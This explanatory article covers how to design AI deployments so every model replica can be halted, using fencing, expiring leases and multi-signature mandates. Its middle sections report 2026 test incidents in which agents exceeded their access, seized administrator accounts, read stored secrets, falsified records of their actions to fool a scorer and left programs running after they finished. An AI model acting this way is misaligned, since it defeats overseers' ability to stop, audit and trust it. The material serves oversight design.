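# Designing AI deployments so that they can be physically shut down

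## How a deployed model runs, and what counts as shutting it down

An AI deployment is the set of computers, software and contracts through which a trained model answers its users. A large commercial model runs as many copies at once, on specialised chips in data centres that usually belong to several companies. Designing a deployment for physical shutdown means choosing its hardware, power supply, networks and permissions so that people can halt every copy, even when ordinary software commands fail.

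Refineries and chemical plants have standardised safety systems that halt a process once conditions become hazardous, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) describe in *AI Kill Switches*. AI has no equivalent yet. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who describes the factory version as one big switch and the AI version as "more of an aspiration than a reality". American legislators have still proposed requiring AI kill switches. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that nobody has made clear what such a switch would shut off. Answering that objection requires knowing what is running and where.

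### From a question to an answer

A model is physically a file of learned numbers called its weights. Anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model. These chips, called accelerators, are processors such as GPUs or Google's TPUs, built for the arithmetic that AI models need. One running copy of the model, loaded on one or more accelerators, is called a replica.

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text travels over the internet to the company's public interface, where software checks the account and passes the request to a router. The router picks a replica to handle it. In *ePACT* (2026), a design for saving energy in model serving, the router picks the active replica with the fewest unfinished requests. The replica first processes the whole question (prefill), then produces the answer piece by piece (decode), sending each piece to the user as it goes. Some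 operators run the two stages on different accelerators, and *Potential Applications of HBF in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) explains that each group then needs the weights in memory to do its part.

A replica usually processes requests from several people in a batch, so halting it interrupts all of their answers at once. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps. The agent's own software calls the model repeatedly and may run on a different machine from the replica, in a different company, so stopping the agent and stopping the model are separate jobs. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which is the model together with the interfaces, filters and other components around it. Much of what people call switching off an AI disables some part of the system and leaves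 the model running.

### How a replica comes to exist

Software has to load a model onto accelerator chips before anyone can use it. *Tangram* (2025) describes this process for one common kind of service. The developer registers the model by uploading its weights to permanent storage, where they receive an identifying number. A controller tracks which servers have free accelerators and which models they already hold. When a request arrives for a model that no server has loaded, the controller looks for idle accelerators and has the model loaded there. After the last request, the running copy of the model stays up for a short idle period. The system then terminates it and clears its weights from the accelerators' memory.

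The control plane is the software that starts, stops and places replicas, while the replicas only answer requests. In *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026), each replica is a "pod" in Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, and may occupy one or more accelerators. A replica of a large model usually occupies several. *WarmServe* (2025) describes how operators split the weights across multiple GPUs, which exchange results at set points in the calculation. The control plane adds replicas when demand rises and removes them when it falls, so their number changes through the day.

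The weights of a popular model exist in many places. One copy is in permanent storage, and *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) notes that each server also receives and holds its own copy. The paper also found that loading the weights accounts for only 5–11% of the time needed for a "cold start", which means starting a replica from nothing. Most of the delay comes from other preparation, chiefly compiling the model's code for the chip.

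Engineers work hard to shorten that delay. *WarmServe* predicts which models users will request and loads their weights onto idle accelerators in advance. *ePACT* keeps the weights of a deactivated replica in accelerator memory so that the replica can restart without reloading them. These techniques are sensible, but they also speed up unwanted restarts, which makes it harder to keep a model stopped.

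A replica can be in more states than "on" and "off". *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* distinguishes a hidden replica, which is awake but receives no new requests, from a sleeping one, which has released its accelerator memory but keeps its pod and its claim on the accelerators. A reactivating replica is returning from sleep. All of them would look stopped on a dashboard that counts only incoming traffic.

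### Who operates each layer

Roughly, the model developer owns the weights and the router, a cloud company owns the servers and accelerators, and a data-centre operator runs the building. Network carriers carry the traffic, and an electric utility supplies the power. The control plane may belong to the developer or the cloud company, depending on the contract.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published unusually full details of how it runs them in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud providers own the data centres and GPUs on which the models run. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own software spreads the work across these providers and four families of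 chip. The company has also begun to set up its own data centres, although partners will find the real estate and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) adds that the filing names a separate firm, Fluidstack, as a provider of data-centre development and operations, and that some planned facilities will rely on on-site gas-fired generators. Asking the local utility to cut the power may not shut those facilities down.

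The developer has even less control when a cloud company sells access to the model as part of its own service, as Amazon does with Bedrock. AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* describes the accounts that run the models as belonging to Amazon's Bedrock team, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that the model providers cannot access them. Amazon presents this as a protection for customers' data, and it is one, but it also means that a developer who wanted to halt those replicas would have to go through Amazon.

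Licensing can leave a developer with no control over how its model runs. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a model's weights, trains them further and runs the result on rented space in a data centre. The developer's contract governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the altered model or the hardware. The paper also points out that serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so more places could run a given model than could have produced it, and those places are smaller and less visible.

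All this explains a contrast that Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation drew when Hall interviewed him. A local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since one can unplug a cable, whereas doing the same thing globally is almost impossible. The hard part is having somebody at every cable. (Who has the legal power to give the order at each layer is a separate difficulty.)

### What counts as shutdown

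Shutdown is a state in which no replica of the model computes and none can restart without human authorisation. Halting 99 of 100 replicas greatly reduces service but is not a shutdown, because users or agents who can find the remaining replica can still use the model. Human authorisation means that a person decides, at the time, to restart the model. An engineer's earlier rule that makes the control plane keep fifty replicas running does not count.

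Shutting down a model in this sense leaves its weights intact. The definition also does not cover whether the model accepts being stopped, which is a separate question from whether people can stop it.

Several lesser actions go by the same name in ordinary speech.

| Action | Do all replicas stop computing? | Can the model resume without a person's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | No | It never stopped |
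| Blocking a user | No | It never stopped |
| Revoking an agent's credentials | No | It never stopped |
| Isolating a cluster from the internet | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Halting every replica, with automatic restart left on | Yes, briefly | Yes |
| Shutdown | Yes | No |
| Destroying the model, by erasing every copy of its weights | Yes | No, and people cannot simply restart it either |

Products already exist for the entries near the top. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. The product then blocks the credentials, such as passwords and keys, that the agent needs for its task. This may be the right tool for a single misbehaving agent, but the replica that the agent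 was calling keeps serving everyone else.

Destruction is at the other extreme, and it is a poor substitute for shutdown because someone who must choose between letting a model run and losing it permanently has good reason to wait for more evidence. It is much easier to order a shutdown on suspicion if people can reverse it the next morning.

Cutting a cluster of servers off from the internet contains it, which may be very valuable, but does not shut it down. Outside users can't reach the replicas, and nothing the replicas produce can get out. But if an agent's software is on the same cluster, it can keep calling the model and reading and writing files there for as long as the power lasts. Isolation may even make the cluster harder to shut down, because the operator can no longer send a software command from outside to halt the replicas.

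Suppose an operator has killed every replica of a model. No accelerator is doing any work for it, so the first half of the definition holds. Then a customer's program sends a routine request. A controller of the kind that *Tangram* describes finds no loaded copy, locates some idle accelerators and starts a new one, although nobody meant to bring the model back. To reach shutdown, the operator must also change the control plane's instructions or make the weights inaccessible to it, everywhere that a control plane could restart the model. Doing this across several sites is a problem in its own right.

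### Levels, owners and actions

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sort the available switches by intervention level, the part of the technology at which someone acts. The levels range from chips and buildings to the software and communications through which an AI system affects the digital world. The CSET team does not claim that these levels exactly match the layers of a real deployment. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the people or firms that have technical control of the switch and can carry out an order. An owner need not be the model's developer.

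At each level, the owner can choose narrow or broad interventions. On the network, an owner can block one address or disconnect many. In the physical infrastructure, an owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. The level is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect. For example, unplugging one accelerator disrupts far fewer people than closing a public interface in software, although hardware interventions sound more drastic.

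The CSET piece lists good questions for most incidents: which intervention would halt the incident with the least disruption, who owns the mechanism, how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or an account may be enough, and the model can keep running. Shutdown is for cases where the model itself is the worry, or where nobody can tell which of its copies are safe. Narrower interventions are not enough in those cases, and whoever orders the shutdown has to find an owner for every replica.

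### Four measures

Four measures can be used to compare mechanisms as different as a software command and a circuit breaker, and a real case shows how they work. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, which Lawfare names as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, and Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls the outcome a "de facto global shutdown". The government later reversed the order. Users worldwide lost access, but an order about access does not require a company to halt any replicas, so the case is best read as a test of blocking a model at its public interface.

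Reach is the share of all running and restartable copies that a mechanism can stop. Suppose a model has 1,000 replicas, of which its developer runs 700, a cloud company runs 250 inside its own service and licensed customers run 50. A command that halts everything the developer runs has a reach of 70%, or less if copies of the weights could be started elsewhere. Stolen copies count even if nobody knows of them, so any figure for reach is an estimate. Blocking the public interface has a reach of zero, because the replicas behind it can go on computing. In June, Anthropic may well have taken the separate step of unloading some of these replicas to free the chips, since its filing, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, describes a company persistently short of computing power.

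Stop time is the longest time between the decision to stop and the last replica halting. It is a maximum because an average could hide a replica that kept running. It excludes the time spent deciding. Under OpenAI's new procedure, as Axios describes it, staff pause a suspicious agent unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and stop time starts only once they decide to pause it. Orderly methods can be slow, because a replica that *ePACT* deactivates takes no new requests but finishes those it has. Its stop time is therefore at least as long as its longest running job takes to finish. *The Wrong Lever*, on the personal blog adakonig, gives a deadline of ninety minutes for the June order, but that deadline is for blocking users' access. Blocking the interface has no stop time as a way of halting replicas, since the last replica never has to halt.

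Reliability is the chance that a mechanism works when someone needs it, including when other things have already failed. A company operates its public interface constantly, so a block on it will probably work in ordinary conditions. But the block is software that depends on correct account checks and routing, and these do fail. InfoQ (2025) relays Anthropic's account of a routing error that affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour in August 2025. Colgan and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system turns its operator's own credentials and monitoring against the operator, in which case a block that relies on them would give very little protection.

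Cost covers the harm and expense of a stop, including a mistaken one, and the expense of keeping the mechanism ready. Blocking an interface needs almost no new equipment, and if the replicas stay loaded, service can return as soon as the block ends. The June block was still costly because the only tool that fitted the order, which was aimed at foreign nationals, also cut off American customers. They lost the two models for nineteen days, by adakonig's count.

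## The case for a stop that does not depend on software, and the case against

Like Anthropic's block in June, the usual command to halt replicas is software. Operators will nearly always try such commands first, because they are quick and cheap. The argument for also having a physical stop, such as a technician opening a circuit breaker, is about what happens if the commands fail. It goes like this:

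1. A software stop passes through computers, accounts and logs that AI agents may also be able to reach.
2. AI agents have already gone beyond the access that their operators meant them to have.
3. Some physical actions that halt an accelerator need none of those computers, accounts or logs.
4. So a physical stop can work when the software stop has failed.

The conclusion is only that a physical stop *can* work. Most serious objections are about whether it would shut down every replica and whether anyone would use it in time.

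### What a software stop relies on

Suppose an engineer wants to halt every replica at one site. The engineer logs in, and an identity service checks the account's permissions. The command crosses the network to the control plane, which deletes the replicas. The engineer then checks a log or dashboard to confirm that it worked. An agent with administrator rights on those systems could lock the engineer's account, start new replicas after the command, or falsify the log. A false log may be the worst of these, because people who think a model has stopped won't look for another way to stop it. Cutting the power stops the replicas at the site even if the agent controls those systems, because accelerators can't compute without electricity.

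Some software stops are less exposed than others. An operator can keep the stop command on separate machines with separate accounts, or grant permissions that expire without a command. The important property is independence from the systems that the agents can reach, and making the stop physical is one way to achieve it, but not the only one.

### What agents did in 2026

The evidence that agents exceed their access comes from security tests that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's review of about 1,300 transcripts, reports that roughly 1,200 agents still found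 a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked.

The agents' actions inside OpenAI matter more for shutdown. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters on 19 July. A longer technical report by OpenAI adds that they obtained access tokens for the cloud services that store secrets and manage permissions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool. The engineer in the example depends on these same kinds of system.

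In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling people. But a person who used such a record to check whether a stop had worked could also be fooled.

None of this shows a software stop failing. OpenAI ended the test with ordinary commands soon after it began to investigate the alert of 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, staff terminated six pods that the agents had created and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI also says the captured cluster supported the virtual machines in which agents worked, which is different from a model's control plane. OpenAI's own account is the only source for these events, because METR's review did not cover the break-in at OpenAI or the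 company's response.

The Anthropic cases are weaker evidence. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models got into the real systems of other organisations during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they did not have to break out of anything. Each run involved a single copy of Claude working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away signs that their targets were real.

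The incidents support the claim that agents can reach systems they were not supposed to reach, at least in tests with reduced safeguards. They do not show a model using that access to stay running, and no model defeated a physical shutdown, because nobody attempted one. A sceptic can fairly say that the need for a physical stop remains hypothetical. Supporters can reply that the first clear demonstration of that need would be an incident in which the software stop had already failed, so breakers should be installed before then.

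### Breakers on a network

A technician who pulls a cable by hand needs no computer. But many data centres control their breakers, generators and cooling through a building-management system, which is networked software with user accounts. In those centres, opening a breaker from the control room depends on software. Backup power may also keep the accelerators running after someone cuts the grid supply.

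A physical stop also depends on the order reaching the person who can carry it out. At Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents collected credentials for the company's internal messaging platform. A manager would use that sort of channel to ask a technician to cut the power. If the message never arrives, or a second message cancels it, the power stays on even if the breaker works.

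*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI could contribute to catastrophe and how safeguards might fail, makes the general point that protections which look separate can fail together if they share communications or infrastructure. An operator therefore learns more by tracing what each protection depends on than by counting protections. For a physical stop, this means following the shutdown order from the decision to the last accelerator and listing every machine, account and message on the way. The physical stop and the software stop could fail together at any item on that list that the agents could also reach.

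A handle on the wall with no network connection passes this test easily. But an intruder or a confused employee can also pull it, so the site needs locks and guards in place of passwords.

### Noticing in time

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a simple off switch may not be enough. They accept that people can disconnect a model that runs on known infrastructure, but they object that the usual argument assumes people will identify the danger in time, can trace it to components within their reach, and can interrupt it without causing a greater hazard.

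A breaker would not have helped OpenAI over the summer, because nobody had decided to stop the model. One of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not grasp what this meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the internal service that supplied software packages. They took the service offline, made repairs and let the security tests resume on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. For almost eight weeks OpenAI had working stop commands and, at various points, evidence that might have justified using them.

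Anthropic's delay was longer. One of its four incidents took place in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August.

Better monitoring would shorten these delays. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But when Anthropic tried a similar new monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the most serious one. The model had written repeatedly that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor also treated this as true.

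Late detection weakens every kind of stop, so it is not a reason to prefer software. It is a bigger problem for physical stops, though, because they tend to shut down more at once. A manager might pause one test on a hunch but want near-certainty before cutting power to a building. OpenAI's long-term aim is a fully autonomous shutdown procedure for severe cases. That would remove the hesitation but make the stop depend on monitoring software again, so it is better as an addition to a manual breaker than as a replacement.

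### What carries on after the model stops

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. In the 2026 incidents, for example, METR found that agents had set up automatic tripwires that sent information back to the message board after the agents had finished. Agents also left a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept fetching new instructions. Halting every accelerator at OpenAI would have cut off the source of those instructions but left the program in place.

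In the worst of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. Stopping the model then would have prevented it from using a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. But someone would still have had to remove the package and warn the people who had it.

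Agents running on a different model can also use keys and code that earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents on another internal OpenAI model found some and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down only the first model would not have prevented this.

### When copies run elsewhere

A breaker stops only the machines it powers. OpenAI was well placed to find every copy of the model behind most of the July activity, because it had never released the model and only a small number of its staff used it. Even so, the shutdown came in stages. Staff reported all work involving that family of models shut down by 23 July. The company dates the end of all training and use of the main model to 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more little-used version from the same family that it had overlooked. Physical switches would not have shortened the search, because someone has to know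 which machines to switch off. If somebody has copied the weights to a machine outside the company, the company may never find every copy.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND Corporation study, Vermeer (2025) considers an extreme case of this problem, in which an AI system has spread or will soon spread around the world, can function without human maintainers, and threatens catastrophe. Vermeer examines three options for how the United States might respond alone and at short notice.

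One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take some 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings also weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding weakens it by a factor of ten, so data centres may be among the harder targets. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the detonations for a first strike. The pulse would also wreck much of the power and communications equipment that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI.

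Shutting down the internet is less destructive but hard to do completely. Vermeer considers attacking the system that routes traffic between large networks, the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses, and the physical exchange points and undersea cables. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the top-level name servers have their headquarters in the United States, which makes these servers the easier target. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

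The remaining option is to release other software against the AI, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two, but it is highly speculative. A program independent enough to succeed might also be impossible to control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable answer once copies of an AI have spread, and that governments should plan and coordinate beforehand and put great weight on prevention. The study does not support dismissing off switches altogether, though people sometimes give this conclusion as a reason to do so. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and says they would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets. If anything, the study strengthens the case for a local stop, because the options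 left after one has failed are so much worse.

### Where a physical stop helps

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". A physical stop is useful before control becomes impossible to regain, while people can still identify and reach the hardware the system runs on and the system cannot re-establish itself elsewhere faster than they can act.

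OpenAI's internal model met the first condition fairly well, except for the version that staff overlooked. If the agents had blocked the stop commands in July, cutting power to the right machines would have been a sensible next step. A model whose weights sit on unknown machines in several countries fails the first condition, and tripping the breakers at the original site will do little to stop it.

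The second condition concerns whether people can halt a site faster than the model can start up at another. Suppose people need six hours to halt a site, and a model with access to spare accelerators needs two hours to start up elsewhere. Halting the sites one at a time would then never stop it. Halting them all at once could, and so could keeping the weights or the spare accelerators out of its reach.

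## Stop commands and permission that expires

Halting every site at once is easier if each site stops by itself unless told to continue. Most replicas, once the control plane starts them, run until a stop command arrives. The alternative is an expiring permission, a time-limited authorisation that a replica must keep renewing to run. An authoriser, which may be a computer or a group of people, issues the renewals and can shut the model down by no longer issuing them.

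When a connection breaks, neither stop commands nor renewals can reach a replica. A replica that runs until it receives a stop command will therefore keep running, while one that needs renewals will stop. Engineers say that a system "fails closed" if it stops when a component or connection fails.

Trains have long had a mechanical version of permission that expires, the dead-man's switch. The driver holds down a handle or pedal, and letting go applies the brakes, so the train stops even if nobody notices that the driver has fainted.

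### Silence is not proof of stopping

A stop command can fail even after the system confirms it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the cancel functions of six widely used programs for building AI agents. All six could report that a run was cancelled and then let one of its actions take effect. In most of them, this happened when the action was running in a separate thread, which the cancellation did not interrupt.

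Khan also tested Temporal, a program that keeps long tasks going through crashes. A task that sent regular heartbeats (signals that it was still working) received the cancellation and did nothing further. An otherwise identical task that sent no heartbeats completed its action after Temporal had reported the cancellation. Temporal delivers cancellations only in reply to heartbeats, so a task can be stopped only if it keeps sending them.

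These tests cover agents' software and provide little evidence about how often a control plane fails to halt a replica. But they are a good reason not to treat a "cancelled" status as evidence that work has stopped.

Ordinary server clusters deal with this problem by forcing an unresponsive machine offline from outside, usually by cutting its power, before anything else may use the shared data. Engineers call this fencing, or STONITH, for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head". Red Hat's guide *Configure Fencing* warns that an unresponsive machine has not necessarily stopped. If two servers share a database and one takes over while the other is still writing, they may corrupt the data.

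The rules for fencing apply almost word for word to AI. The documentation for the cluster program Pacemaker, as distributed with the Debian operating system, requires that a fencing device not depend on its target working properly or share the cluster's network. At least one device must also have a power supply separate from the target's. From outside, a machine without power looks the same as a machine without a network connection, and a controller that loses power along with its target cannot determine which has happened. Some fencing devices log in to the target and issue a shutdown command. The documentation accepts these for testing "but never for production", although many software stops for AI replicas work in much the same way.

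Red Hat's current manual lists rebooting as the standard fencing action, so an operator who wants to shut down an AI server has to select "off" instead. Otherwise the server will come back and the control plane may load the model again. Two servers that lose contact can also fence each other, because each treats the other as failed. Red Hat recommends a delay on one side to prevent this. In larger clusters, a majority of servers determines which servers may fence others.

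If no fencing device works, someone has to check in person that the machine is off. Red Hat's *Managing Nodes with Fence Devices* describes a command for confirming this, and warns that data can be corrupted if the person is wrong. Checking in person is manageable for one server but would be slow for thousands of replicas in other companies' buildings.

### Leases

Expiring permission lets an authoriser conclude that a machine has stopped without having to contact it. The idea comes from *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which addressed a problem with shared files. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server, and the server had to avoid changing a file while a workstation still relied on the old version. Gray and Cheriton gave each workstation a lease, which grants specified rights for a limited time.

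In one example, a workstation obtains a ten-second lease on a program, which lets it use its own copy during that time without consulting the server. If somebody installs a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If one of them does not respond, the server waits until that lease runs out and then goes ahead, so a broken connection delays the installation by a few seconds.

The revised Andrew file system had no expiry and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes to files. A workstation that lost contact with the server could keep using outdated files, and only a routine check every ten minutes limited how long this lasted.

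Short leases also add little load to the server. On the file traffic that Gray and Cheriton measured, the load with ten-second leases was within 5% of what leases that never expired would have produced. An AI deployment could renew far less often. If 1,000 replicas each renew every five minutes, the authoriser handles between three and four requests a second.

*Provably safe systems* (2023) applies the idea to AI by proposing cryptographic tokens that expire after a short time. The issuer could shut down every AI system that depends on the tokens by no longer issuing them. The paper compares this to dangerous bacteria that scientists breed to need a rare chemical, so that any that escape the laboratory die. Expiry also helps with the restart problem, because any new replica that the control plane starts after a shutdown also needs a permission, and the authoriser will not issue one.

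Permissions like these already determine which data centre may run a service. A program called Booth coordinates clusters in different places using tickets, each of which gives one site the right to run certain services, according to SUSE's *Conceptual overview*. An administrator can revoke a ticket at any time as long as the site holding it is reachable, according to Debian's *boothd* manual. Otherwise, the remaining sites wait for the ticket to expire, which takes ten minutes by default. An optional delay of perhaps another minute gives the lost site time to stop its services.

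Booth is designed to move a service safely from one site to another so that it keeps running somewhere. Its combination of methods would still suit an AI shutdown, because a stop command can halt the reachable replicas in seconds and the others stop when their permission expires.

### The longest a stop can take

Suppose a permission lasts for a time L. In the worst case, the authoriser renews a replica's permission just before people decide to stop the model, and the replica can keep running for the whole of L.

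Its clock may also run slow. If the clock's error is at most a fraction e, a permission of length L lasts at most about L(1+e) in real time. When the permission expires, the replica may need some further time d to finish or abandon its work. So:

**stop time ≤ L(1+e) + d, approximately**

If permissions last one hour, the clock runs 1% slow and finishing takes ten minutes, the bound is about 71 minutes. A clock that slow would lose more than 14 minutes a day, so in practice accidental clock error adds very little.

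The formula assumes that the replica counts L from when it requested the renewal. If it counted from when the reply arrived, a delayed message would lengthen the permission. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* describes the system that Google's programs use to agree on which of them is in charge. That system makes the same kind of allowance for time in transit.

An operator can shorten d by halting machines without waiting for their services to stop in order. SUSE notes that an orderly stop can take a long time after a site loses its ticket, and offers a setting called a "dead man dependency" that fences the machines at once. The site may then lose data it has not yet written. A replica's weights do not change while it answers questions, so a sudden halt would mostly lose half-finished answers and interrupt agents mid-task.

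### How often it stops by mistake

Short permissions allow a fast stop, but they also cause healthy replicas to halt during a fairly short outage of the authoriser. Suppose each permission lasts L minutes and replicas renew every r minutes. When the authoriser fails, a replica that was about to renew has L−r minutes left, and one that has just renewed has L. Replicas therefore start to halt once the outage exceeds L−r minutes, and all of them halt if it exceeds L.

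If an authoriser fails four times a year and its outages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 minutes, the chance that an outage lasts longer than t minutes is exp(−t/30). If r is five minutes and L is one hour, the expected number of needless stops is 4 × exp(−55/30), or about 0.64 a year. If L is six hours, it is 4 × exp(−355/30), which is about 0.00003 a year, or about one every 34,000 years.

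The second figure is unreliable because it assumes that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, under which an outage that has lasted five hours is as likely to end in the next minute as one that has just begun. In practice, an outage that has lasted five hours is less likely to end in the next minute, because the obvious repairs have usually failed by then.

A small change to the assumptions shows how much this matters. Suppose 97% of outages average 20 minutes and the other 3% average six hours, with durations in each group exponentially distributed. The overall mean is still about 30 minutes. The table compares the two cases for r = 5 minutes, e = 1% and d = 10 minutes.

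| Permission length (L) | Longest stop time | Needless stops a year, exponential outages | Needless stops a year, with a few long outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 11 minutes | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| 6 hours | 6 hours 14 minutes | 0.00003 | 0.045 |

With a few long outages, six-hour permissions produce a needless stop about every 22 years, roughly 1,500 times as often as the simple model predicts. That may still be acceptable, but an operator who chose six hours because of the simple model would be accepting five extra hours of stop time for far less protection against needless stops than they expected.

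Frequent renewal reduces needless stops with fewer drawbacks. Booth by default renews a ticket halfway through its term. For a one-hour permission and exponential outages, renewing at the halfway point would cause about 1.5 needless stops a year, compared with 0.64 under frequent renewal. The permission length L also has a practical minimum because the system needs time to resend lost messages. SUSE advises against tickets shorter than two minutes.

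### A site that loses contact

When a site stops receiving renewals, the authoriser may have decided to stop the model, or a digger may have cut a cable, and the two look the same from inside the site. If the site keeps serving, nobody can stop the model by withholding renewals, but if it stops, a broken cable is enough to interrupt service to its users.

Better engineering can make this situation rarer but cannot remove the need to choose. SUSE describes adding an arbitrator, a machine at a third location. If site A cannot reach site B but the arbitrator can, then B must still be running. This helps the rest of the system respond to B, but it does not help a site that has lost contact with all the others.

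A grace period doesn't avoid the choice either. Chubby normally extends a program's session by 12 seconds at a time. If an extension runs out, the program has another 45 seconds to restore contact. During that time, it stops using its stored data and can suspend its work. An AI replica could similarly finish its current answers and refuse new tasks. This would make a brief interruption less disruptive, but the extra time counts towards stop time, just as a longer L would.

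By contrast, Booth's manual tickets never expire, and a site that goes offline keeps its ticket until an administrator revokes it. This is reasonable for a database that must stay available in one place. But with a model that people may need to recall, cutting a site's connection would also disable the stop.

Failing closed also lets anyone who can block a site's renewals for longer than L halt its replicas. The connection to the authoriser therefore needs protection even if nobody is trying to keep a model running against its operators' wishes.

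### Approval by several people

In most designs, the authoriser would be software that renews permissions automatically. This protects against a lost connection, but people still have to notice a problem and tell the authoriser to stop. Sending one stop command instead of thousands is an improvement, but it falls short of a dead-man's switch, which requires a person to keep acting for the machine to keep running.

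People won't sign a renewal every five minutes. A workable compromise is for them to sign a daily mandate that lets software issue hourly permissions, none of which may outlast the mandate. The model then stops within about a day if people do nothing, and within about an hour if they tell the software to stop issuing permissions.

One person should probably not hold this power alone, because that person could be ill, mistaken or under threat. A cryptographic scheme can require signatures from, say, three of five key holders. Any three of them can then keep the model running by signing or stop it by refusing to sign.

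The number required trades wrongful stops against failures to stop. Suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of being unable to sign on a day when the model should run. Suppose also that on a day when it should stop, each has a 5% chance of signing anyway, perhaps because a thief has the key. If these failures are independent, the chances for one daily mandate are:

| Signatures needed to continue | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of a failure to stop |
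|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |

Requiring all five signatures would wrongly stop the model every four or five days, while requiring three would do so about once every two and a half years. If the holders instead have to approve a *stop command*, each extra signature required makes the model harder to stop.

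The weak assumption here is that the holders are independent. Five holders who work for one company may all follow the same instruction from its chief executive. If all five receive requests through one messaging system, they may all be unreachable at once or all see the same forged message.

### If the authoriser fails

An authoriser running on one machine would be a single point of failure. It can instead run as several copies that vote, a long-established protection against the breakdown of individual machines. Chubby's servers elect a master, and if it fails, the others usually elect a new one within a few seconds. Two recent elections reported in the Chubby paper took four and six seconds, and the slowest took about 30. With hourly permissions renewed every five minutes, no AI replica would halt during an election of that length.

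Voting does not help if every copy receives the same faulty update or depends on one cloud company that has an outage. These failures cause the long outages in the table above, so an operator should run the copies in different places and avoid updating them all at once.

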